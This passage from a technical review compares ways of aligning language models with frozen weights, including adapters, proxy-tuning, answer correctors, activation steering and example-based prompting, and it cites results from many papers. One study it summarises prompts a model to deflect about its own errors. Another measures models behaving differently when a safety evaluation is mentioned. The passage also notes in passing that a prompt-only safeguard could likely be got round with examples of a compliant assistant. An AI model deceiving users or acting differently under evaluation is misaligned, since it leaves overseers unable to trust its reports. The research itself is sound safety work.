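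On conversation tests, this did about as well as training the whole model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 45.1%, compared with 45.5% for full DPO. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.2% to 72.7%, and to 65.5% when the researchers doubled the layer's influence. The MMLU score fell by only one point. With the layer at normal strength, Llama 3.1 8B instead gained almost four points on GSM8K.

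The Qwen model lost those ten points even though it kept all its original weights, because the new layer changed the input to every layer above it. Apple's adapters avoid this problem because they only affect the final scores. However, Zhu and colleagues' mathematics results don't include the fully trained model, so they don't show which approach would have lost more.

The second turn of MT-Bench does allow a direct comparison. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.01 before preference training, 6.70 with the added layer and 7.80 with full DPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute the added layer's drop to preference data that contained only single-turn conversations. But full DPO raised the score with the same data, so that can't be the whole explanation. The added layer also scored slightly below full DPO on the second turn in the three other models they tested.

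### Adjusting alignment after training

Zhu and colleagues wanted to let users choose the strength of alignment. Decoding-time realignment, which Tianlin Liu and colleagues published in 2024, already allowed this. It runs the versions of a model from before and after preference fine-tuning together and mixes their token scores in a chosen proportion.

The method follows from the formula for the ideal RLHF distribution. If $p_\beta$ is that distribution for penalty weight $\beta$, the ratio $p_\beta / p_0$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising the ratio to a power $s$ multiplies the reward by $s$, which has the same effect as changing the penalty weight:

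$$p_{\beta/s}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_\beta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{s}$$

Setting $s$ to 0.5 is therefore like training with twice the penalty. The match is exact for whole answers, but the system has to approximate it one token at a time.

Decoding-time realignment still requires fine-tuning, since one of the two models it mixes is the fine-tuned one, but it lets a developer try different alignment strengths without another training run. Krishna and colleagues applied the same mixing to Zephyr and its LoRA version and got a smooth trade-off, in which MT-Bench scores rose as safety fell. Mixing let them choose the size of the alignment tax, whereas the classifier reduced the tax at a given level of safety.

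### Starting from a purely pretrained model

All the models so far had been through some tuning before the researchers froze them. Proxy-tuning is an exception. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, started from the pretrained versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters and never changed their weights. They ran two smaller models alongside, the pretrained and tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The difference between the small models' scores for a token represents what tuning changed, and the method adds it to the large model's score:

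$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \big(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, pretrained}}\big)$$

Meta's own tuned 70-billion-parameter model provides the comparison.

| Test | Pretrained 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Tuned 70B | Tuned 7B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| School mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 23.0% |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
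| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 55.9% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 81.3% |

The proxy-tuned and tuned 70-billion-parameter models are equally safe on the toxicity test, which checks whether a model will continue a list of hateful statements. The test is narrow, but it makes this one of the few comparisons at matched safety. Proxy-tuning came close to direct tuning on instructions and fell 20 points short on mathematics. Liu and colleagues calculate that it closed 88% of the gap between the pretrained and tuned models on average, but the results were uneven across tests. The pretrained model's low scores also reflect the test conditions, since it received no worked examples showing what kind of answer to give.

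On the open TruthfulQA questions, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% of the directly tuned model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve more knowledge, which would fit the loss of factual recall that Huang and colleagues found in tuned models. This explanation gets less support from another experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which they tuned models specifically to answer trivia questions. Direct tuning scored slightly higher than proxy-tuning at 70 billion parameters (63.1% against 62.7%) and led by more at 13 billion (59.5% against 55.9%). Trivia tests recall more directly, but a model trained on trivia is also unlikely to lose that skill.

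Proxy-tuning shows that a frozen pretrained model can be both helpful and safe. But the helpfulness comes from a smaller model trained with instruction tuning and RLHF, so the system still depends on preference fine-tuning.

### Correcting the finished answer

In another frozen design, a second model rewrites the main model's finished answer. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such a corrector in *Aligner*, using questions paired with an original answer and an improved one. They first trained it to copy answers unchanged so that it would learn to leave good ones alone. Because the corrector needs only the main model's text output, it also works with commercial models whose weights are private.

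They tested it on 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several versions of Llama 2, all of them already tuned. On two sets of safety-related questions, a 7-billion-parameter corrector improved helpfulness by 21.9% on average and harmlessness by 23.8%. (The 68.9% gain in helpfulness in the paper's abstract comes from two other tests, on empathy and on summarizing dialogues.)

These results show that a component can act on every answer without making the system less helpful. On one question set, however, the corrector made Llama-2-70B-Chat 4.1% more harmless but 6.6% less helpful. With a larger, 13-billion-parameter corrector, helpfulness rose 6.3% instead, which suggests that the smaller one was too weak to improve answers from a much larger model. The main results compare each system with its uncorrected version and don't test programming or mathematics, where rewriting an answer could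 easily introduce a mistake.

### The cost of running the added parts

Most frozen designs need extra computation for every request. The table compares this extra computation with what the main model needs alone. The figures for proxy-tuning and Aligner are rough estimates based on parameter counts, and the Aligner estimate assumes the corrected answer is about as long as the original.

| Design | Extra computation per request |
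|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, or LoRA added into the weights | None |
| LST+ with classifier | Under 2% |
| Duplicated layers with classifier | Under 8% |
| Separate 7B guard for a 7B model | 100% |
| Decoding-time realignment | About 100% |
| Proxy-tuning a 13B model | About 110% |
| Proxy-tuning a 70B model | About 20% |
| Aligner-7B on a 7B model | About 100% |
| Aligner-7B on a 70B model | About 10% |
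| Best-of-$N$ | $N-1$ more answers, plus scoring |

Apple's adapters add little computation because they reuse the main model's activations. In a separate test with a tuned Qwen model, a side adapter was also at least as good as a 7-billion-parameter guard at recognizing unsafe requests and answers. For requests, it scored 0.93 and the guard scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One LST adapter added about 5% to the running time, and the duplicated layers added about 7%. These increases are larger than the added computation suggests, but Krishna and colleagues hadn't optimized their code for speed.

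Zhu and colleagues' added layer uses less memory than decoding-time realignment because it stores only one copy of the original model. At intermediate strengths, it still sends both the aligned and the unaligned input through every layer. Aligner adds a delay as well as computation, because the corrector can't start until it has the original answer.

Frozen designs can require fewer training resources. Ji and colleagues estimate that DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 11 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter corrector, and RLHF more than 22 times. The reduction is modest for smaller models. Wu and colleagues' full DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model took about five hours on four GPUs. A busy service that runs a second model on every request could soon use more computation than that.

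## Can a model lose capability while its weights stay fixed?

A model can lose capability while its weights stay fixed, and the loss can be severe. Zhu and colleagues trained a new layer beneath a frozen Qwen model, and the model's score on school mathematics fell by almost ten points. That layer added many new weights, so activation steering is a cleaner test, because in its basic form it adds only a fixed vector of a few thousand numbers.

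### How steering works

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a common version called contrastive activation addition. To steer refusal, for example, a developer collects $N$ requests and pairs each with two answers, one that refuses and one that complies. The model reads the request with each answer in turn, and the developer records its activations at a chosen layer, $h^+$ for the refusal and $h^-$ for the other answer. The average difference gives a direction:

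$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big)$$

Anything the two answers share, such as their topic, should largely cancel out. During generation, the system adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation $x_t$ at that layer for each token $t$:

$$x'_t = x_t + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one away from it. At $\alpha = 0$, the original model runs unchanged.

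The layers above perform the same operations as before, but on altered values. This can change the next token, and the rest of the answer then depends on both that token and the altered activations. The best layer varies by model. Raj's procedure selected layers 11 to 16 of 32 in three models, but layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5.

### Stronger steering brings larger side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 steering methods with LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting on tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The aim was to make a model bring a given concept into its answers, and a language model scored the result from 0 to 2. The paper measured side effects by averaging the changes on eleven measures, with each change expressed as a share of the measure's full range. These measures included fluency, relevance,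 MMLU, mathematics, social bias and refusal of harmless requests.

Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, learns directions for every layer and adjusts the strength token by token. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points and worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt also caused more side effects. For each concept, the prompt was a short instruction written by another language model.

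This result barely depends on how much weight each measure gets. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99% of them no method beat the prompt on both counts. The share fell to about 90% when they let a few measures dominate.

Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, so a frozen design did better here. The next table includes fine-tuning and shows changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 2, for the larger model on English instructions.

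| Method | Weights | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Frozen | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | Frozen | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Simple difference vector | Frozen | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| LoRA | Changed | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | Changed | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

A-PSR did better than LoRA, while the simple difference vector did much worse. Whether a method changed the weights therefore says little about the size of its side effects. Both kinds of fine-tuning used only 72 examples per concept and ran at a single strength, so they could probably do better. (Yang and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning on fewer concepts than the other methods.)

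The experiment wasn't mainly about safety, and the instructions were to include the concept even where it didn't fit, so some loss of relevance was part of the task. The prompt worked well because Gemma's developers had already tuned the model to follow instructions. A model that had only been pretrained might not respond as reliably.

### Settings that looked safe

A developer could try to set a limit on the damage in advance. Raj tested this with four tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases. In each case, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss also had to stay within the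 limit.

With a one-point limit, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, only 9 stayed within the limit on new questions. Some of these failures may be due to sampling noise. If steering changed the result on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the confidence interval would still extend 1.1 points below zero, so a harmless setting would fail. A three-point limit allowed some steering in 55 cases, and in 40 of them the setting still shifted the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions.

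Raj then tried the three-point settings on two tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. The mathematics test used only 64 questions, and 42 of the 56 results were compatible with no loss. The average is stronger evidence than any single result, although every case used the same 64 questions.

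The type of test may explain the difference, as it seemed to with RLHF. The three original tests are multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires a model to write several correct steps, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

Some of these settings didn't even produce the intended behaviour in free-form answers. Steering towards refusal gave an average refusal score of 2.51 on a 0–4 scale, compared with 2.62 without steering. Steering away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. These tests used only 24 prompts per behaviour, but they suggest that a developer could lose capability without gaining safety.

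### Effects on other behaviours

Capability tests cover only part of what steering can change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers steered about 50 of these behaviours one at a time and generated around 128,000 answers per model. Another language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours.

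Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable effect, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern, in which answers became either longer and more explanatory or shorter and plainer, accounted for about 64% of the variation. These changes are spillover if the developer didn't intend them, even though many aren't losses of capability and some users would welcome a shorter answer.

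The side effects also depend on which of two behaviours the developer steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with reliable effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. This limits corrections based on the angle between two steering vectors, such as the matrix of cosines in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering*, because the angle is the same in either order. Ong and colleagues found that similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

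### A threshold in the wrong place

An obvious remedy is to steer the model only when necessary, much as Apple's classifier switched on its side adapters. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, applied this idea to individual tokens in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and the affected user asks about it. They used one system prompt to instruct the model to report truthfully and another to instruct it to deflect.

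They then trained a simple classifier to separate the activations from the honest and dishonest answers. It supplied a direction $\hat v$ of length one and a threshold $m$. For a token with activation $h$, the projection $\rho = \langle h, \hat v\rangle$ measures how far it lies towards the honest side. Two of their methods leave a token alone if $\rho \ge m$ and otherwise change it in one of these ways:

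$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad \text{(target)}$$

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad \text{(mirror)}$$

Target steering moves every token below the threshold to the same point $s$ on the honest side. Mirror steering moves a token in proportion to its distance below the threshold. Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.

Herbster and colleagues also built a version for compassion. The table shows honesty and compassion scores, out of 100, when the model's system prompt contained instructions to behave badly. Each MMLU column shows accuracy with the corresponding steering.

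| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Target steering for honesty lost 16 points on MMLU, more than fixed steering did, even though it was supposed to leave harmless text alone. The classifier had learned to separate honest from dishonest answers about past mistakes, and exam questions fit neither category. The position of the threshold caused the loss, because many neutral tokens in Llama fell below it and the method corrected them as if they were dishonest.

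The size of the correction probably made this worse. At the chosen setting, the target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer, and target steering moved even a token just below the threshold all the way there. Mirror steering barely moves such a token, and it lost only about three points. It also restored less honesty in this test, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. The two methods were closer on MASK, a separate honesty test, where target steering raised the score from 53.6% to 81.2% and mirror steering raised it to 75.5%.

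The capability loss from target steering varies with the behaviour and the model. The method lost only four points, rather than 16, when steering for compassion, and it preserved capability on Qwen3.6-27B. So a developer would need to test each combination of model and behaviour, including on inputs unrelated to the behaviour.

Fixed steering gave the most extreme result. At high strengths of compassion steering, MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, even though the model's weights had not changed.

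### Steering every input or only some

MMLU questions rarely resemble dangerous requests, so they are an easy test for a method that steers selectively. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a harder one. For each of four tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours, five that kept the request's structure and five that reused its alarming words.

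The table compares four ways of steering the models towards refusal, with results averaged across the four models. AST steers every input, while CAST steers only when the activations match a chosen pattern. AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to how harmful the request seems. AlphaSteer learns how strongly to steer, under a constraint intended to protect ordinary requests.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
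|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | 63.8% |
| AST | 90.3% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | 62.5% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | 57.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | 56.8% |

Steering every input lowered MMLU scores by more than 16 points and made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. CAST nearly eliminated the MMLU loss but stopped fewer harmful requests. AdaSteer is a fairer comparison because it refused almost as many harmful requests as AST. It answered far more of the harmless requests and lost six points on MMLU. Conditional steering helps, but none of these methods avoided side effects.

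A general benchmark can miss the damage from steering. CAST lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the model then answered 70.8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 97.1%. Steering only selected inputs reduces unwanted effects on other inputs but adds errors in choosing which inputs to steer.

AlphaSteer preserved more harmless neighbours (harmless requests that sound dangerous) on average than the other methods, but it lost about ten points on MMLU with both Mistral 7B and Gemma 4B. A developer who tested only those requests would have missed that loss.

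### Forecasting, weakening and switching off

Steering does give developers more control over side effects than training does. Ong and colleagues developed a way to forecast some of them using only unsteered answers, about 2,000 or fewer per model. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer. They also trained a probe $r_j$ to estimate behaviour $j$ from the later activations. The forecast effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

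$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j\rangle$$

The method predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time for the tenth of side effects it forecast to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted size less well, and ranking behaviours by how strongly they usually react identified the largest effects better. The forecasts are also about behaviours such as concision, so a developer can't use them to predict how many points a model will lose on MMLU.

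A developer can also reduce the steering strength. In Raj's experiments, weaker steering tended to do less damage to both text prediction and mathematics. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering improved scores on unrelated tests. But weaker steering usually has less of the intended effect, and under Raj's strictest limit the best strength was often zero.

A developer can restore the original model exactly, even for a single request, by setting the steering strength to zero. Herbster and colleagues found no measurable slowdown from any of their three methods. Forgetting can't be switched off this way, because a developer who returns to the old weights loses everything else the new training taught. Steering is closer to the suppression seen in the forgetting experiments, except that a developer knows exactly how to undo it.

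Switching steering off also removes the safety it provided, and restores only the model the developer froze, which in most of these experiments was a tuned model. While the target method is steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty, the model scores 65.8% on MMLU, even though the same weights can score 82.2%. Fixed weights guarantee that the developer can recover the lost capability, but users may still lack it while the safety measure is on.

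## How usable is a pretrained model without tuning?

Freezing a model right after pretraining avoids the losses from tuning, but the developer then has to get useful answers from a model that hasn't been trained to give them.

### What it does with a plain question

Because a pretrained model only continues text, it may not answer a plain question at all. In an invented example, a user types "How long should I boil an egg?" and the model continues:

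Every week, readers ask us how to stop an egg's shell from cracking and whether they can reheat a boiled egg. In today's column, we look at the best pans for a small kitchen.

A pretrained model asked for a boiling time can produce a plausible cookery page that never gives it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four common failures: the model repeats the question, writes further questions, adds background, or gives a thin or incoherent answer.

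Pretrained models also tend to keep generating text after they have answered. Tuning teaches a model to end each answer with a special marker, and the software stops generating when the marker appears. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) got a sensible answer from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, but they had to cut the text off because the model didn't stop by itself.

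They also measured how much each part of a prompt helps. GPT-4o scored the answers to 200 requests on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 2.12 |
| Labels marking the question and the answer | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| Labels and a system prompt | 3.25 | 3.81 |
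| Labels, a system prompt and three worked examples | 4.19 | 4.83 |

The examples did most of the work. On their own, they brought the smaller model to 4.28 and the larger one to 4.73.

Some pretrained models are more usable without tuning than others. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes pretrained Qwen3 models that broke a goal into ordered, usable steps, while Llama 3 models often repeated themselves or echoed the prompt. Newer models can still continue an instruction as if it were ordinary text, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows with the pretrained version of Ministral 3, a small Mistral model from December 2025.

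### The case that a prompt is enough

The URIAL prompt, which Lin and colleagues published in December 2023, is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request. The answers in its three worked examples open warmly, list numbered points and end with a summary. In one example, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer explains why that is wrong and suggests better ways to deal with the friend.

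In the main test, OpenAI models scored responses to 1,000 requests on the same six qualities. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Meta's tuned version. For the weaker Llama-2-7B, the tuned version scored higher, at 4.47 compared with 4.33 for URIAL.

Lin and colleagues argue that this works because tuning mostly changes a model's style, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. To test this, they had a tuned model answer a question $q$ with tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$ and checked how highly the pretrained model ranked each one in the same position:

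$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ in } P_{\text{pretrained}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

The tuned version of Llama-2-7B produced the pretrained model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time, and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank", and words used in refusals. The two models' tokens matched more often later in the answer.

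This is good evidence that much of the knowledge was already there, but it understates what tuning does. At each position, the pretrained model continued text the tuned model had already written, so it never had to start the answer on its own. Also, 7.8% of a 250-token answer is about 20 tokens, and a single one can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

The scoring probably favored URIAL too. Two of the six qualities were clarity and engagement, which the worked examples were designed to display.

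### Second turns and decoding settings

In May 2024, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues replied in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* with results on MT-Bench, whose two-turn conversations made up only 8% of the original test. They compared nine pretrained models using URIAL with the developers' tuned versions. The table shows scores for seven of them on a scale of 1 to 10.

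| Model | First turn: URIAL / tuned | Second turn: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the same two models on which it had beaten tuning in the original paper. It lost in all nine cases when scores were averaged over both turns. A poor setup probably doesn't explain these losses, because seven of the nine URIAL results came from the URIAL project's own repository. GPT-4's tuned score may be somewhat inflated, since GPT-4 was also the judge.

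The gap widened with newer models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it grew from 0.09 points in version 2 (2023) to 2.34 in version 3 (2024), because the tuned model improved a lot while the pretrained model with URIAL got worse.

Part of the second-turn problem is easy to fix. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, still a point below the tuned model. Adding single-turn examples improved the first-turn score, but only up to about 10 to 30 examples. A search for the best additional examples raised the first-turn score to 7.81, though the search chose them by their effect on the same benchmark.

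Much of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings, the rules for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. URIAL always takes the most probable token (temperature 0) and penalizes tokens that have already appeared. With these settings, the pretrained Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At temperature 1, where the system samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, answers were worse even with URIAL. This is a problem for anyone who prefers a pretrained model for its calibration or variety, because those are properties of the unaltered probabilities.

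Prompting compares better with tuning when the tuning is light. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B v0.2 the same examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. With up to 50 examples, the two methods were about equal on the first turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompt. Tuning was better on the second turn for both models, even though the tuning examples had only one turn each.

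### A better prompt against an early tuned model

In *RIDE* (February 2025), Hua, Qu and colleagues tried to improve on URIAL by choosing examples systematically. They measured how much each candidate example improved a model's answers, had GPT-4o rewrite the best ones in a more effective style, and searched for good sets of three. They reported that a pretrained Mistral-7B with the resulting prompts could outperform its tuned version on three benchmarks. Every row of the table except the last uses the pretrained model.

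| Prompt | General test (1–5) | AlpacaEval (1–5) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Safety (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 4.50 | 4.34 | 6.46 | 4.89 |
| RIDE, no safety example | 4.55 | 4.56 | 6.74 | 4.13 |
| RIDE, safety example in the general style | 4.55 | 4.52 | 6.43 | 4.50 |
| RIDE, safety example written as a refusal | 4.60 | 4.47 | 6.52 | 4.89 |
| Tuned Mistral-7B | 4.03 | 4.09 | 6.59 | – |

Only the RIDE prompt without a safety example beat the tuned model on all three benchmarks, and it was also the least safe. The tuned model was Mistral's first, from 2023. Its successor scored 7.64 on MT-Bench in Zhao and colleagues' tests, well above any of the RIDE prompts, although it was built on a later pretrained model. RIDE shows that better examples help, but it does little to answer the objection that tuning has since improved.

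### Safety that depends on the prompt

Pretrained models are unsafe without examples in the prompt. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 out of 5 for safety when the prompt used only a template to mark the question and answer. With URIAL, which adds examples to the prompt, it scored 4.96, almost level with the tuned model's 5.00.

Smaller or weaker models benefited less. Llama-2-7B scored 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight, but the extra examples slightly lowered all its other scores. OLMo-7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored only 2.70 with URIAL in tests by Hua and colleagues. The choice of examples also matters. Llama-2-7B scored 4.45 with RIDE's refusal example and 2.81 with the set that had no safety example.

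A prompt can also make a model safer but less helpful. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, adding URIAL's system prompt to the examples raised Llama-2-7B's safety from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. The 70-billion-parameter model showed no such trade-off.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the prompt would resist determined attackers. Lin and colleagues took their 200 safety requests from two existing collections, so the requests were not written to defeat this particular prompt. Zhao and colleagues did not study safety. A pretrained model has not been trained to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's text, so an attacker could probably get around the prompt by adding examples of an assistant that complies with everything.

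### Precise instructions, long tasks and tools

The prompt takes up little room in current models, except small ones with short input limits. Its 1,011 tokens are less than 1% of the 128,000 that Llama 3.1 can read at once, and a developer can process them once and reuse the result for every request. With OLMo-7B, Hua and colleagues had to cut some of their examples short, which slightly lowered several scores.

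The prompt's effect on the answers is more of a problem. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on four kinds of task. The first three rows show percentages, and the last shows a score from 1 to 10.

| Task | Pretrained, no prompt | Pretrained with URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 42.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 |
| Steps in using tools | – | 46.9 | 41.3 |
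| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 3.46 | 5.34 | 6.31 |

URIAL lowered factual recall by eight points, an alignment tax that came from the prompt alone. Some of that loss may be due to scoring, because URIAL's examples open with pleasantries and an answer counted only if it appeared in the first sentence. But the ranking agrees with *The Alignment Paradox*, where pretrained models also recalled more facts than tuned ones.

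URIAL hardly helped the largest model follow precise instructions, such as a required format, and it made the smaller models worse at this. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 26.5% without a prompt to 20.6% with URIAL, likely because the model copied the style of the examples when the user had asked for something else.

The prompted model's lead on tools is less impressive than it looks. The test had only 100 samples and assessed separate steps, such as planning or retrieving information, so it didn't measure whether the model could finish a long task. The comparison model, the tuned version of Llama 2, is also weak by current standards. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

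A purely pretrained model probably does worst on long tasks that involve tools because, as *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes, pretraining data usually include almost no records of agents at work. Developers of leading coding models therefore add a separate stage before the usual tuning, with hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agent data, and three worked examples can't supply much of that.

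### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

The newest model in the URIAL, Zhao and RIDE comparisons is Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Later work has tested newer pretrained models, but on narrower questions and usually as controls in other experiments.

The most direct comparison uses Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute released in late 2025. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested the pretrained and tuned 7-billion-parameter versions on the same prompts. The pretrained model's replies averaged 433 tokens, and the tuned model's averaged 31. The tuned model refused 19 to 34 percentage points more often and complied with harmful requests 13 to 23 points less often, depending on whether the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation, a live deployment or neither.

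*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real-world statistics in several model families, including Gemma 3. In every family, the tuned models did as well as their pretrained versions or better, though scores on individual tasks occasionally fell. On some tasks tuning raised the score from zero, but a zero may mean only that the pretrained model didn't answer in a form the test could score.

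Worked examples remove some of this disadvantage. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), pretrained and tuned versions listed acceptable answers equally well when both received the same three examples, although the tuned model did slightly better with its own chat template. But in *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models 32 examples each of how to detect illicit promotion, the tuned version was still more accurate in all three families.

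None of this repeats the URIAL comparison on a recent large model. A current pretrained model might do better with a good prompt than Llama 3.1 did, but the tuned model it would be compared with would also be much stronger.

### Instruction data inside "base" models

One reason to expect better results from recent pretrained models is that many were already trained on instructions. Developers now often add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes midtraining data as more specialized, often including code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. Developers may still call the resulting model a "base" model.

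The Allen Institute's open releases show that a base model may already have been trained on instructions. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the midtraining data for OLMo 2 included 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report lists instruction following among the contents of a 100-billion-token midtraining mix for the model released as "Base". Even so, the pretrained Olmo 3 behaved very differently from its tuned version, so some exposure to instructions doesn't turn a model into an assistant.

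Instruction following is a common goal of midtraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) lists Qwen3, Kimi K1.5 and Phi-4 among the models whose developers stated this goal. It doesn't list Llama 3, so a difference in midtraining may help explain why pretrained Qwen3 gave more usable answers than pretrained Llama 3. In *OctoThinker* (2025), instruction data made up only 1% of the midtraining mix but improved results after reinforcement learning. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts whole pretraining datasets, one of them about 300 billion tokens, into instructions and answers.

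Instructions can also get into pretraining data by accident. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent pretrained models may have learned from other models' output. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example and compares it to the uncontaminated steel made before nuclear testing.

This weakens the distinction between pretrained and tuned models. Freezing such a "base" model, like freezing a tuned one, preserves any forgetting from its earlier training. Midtraining could well cause such forgetting, given what Harmon and colleagues found for further pretraining on code and mathematics.

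### Who still releases pretrained models

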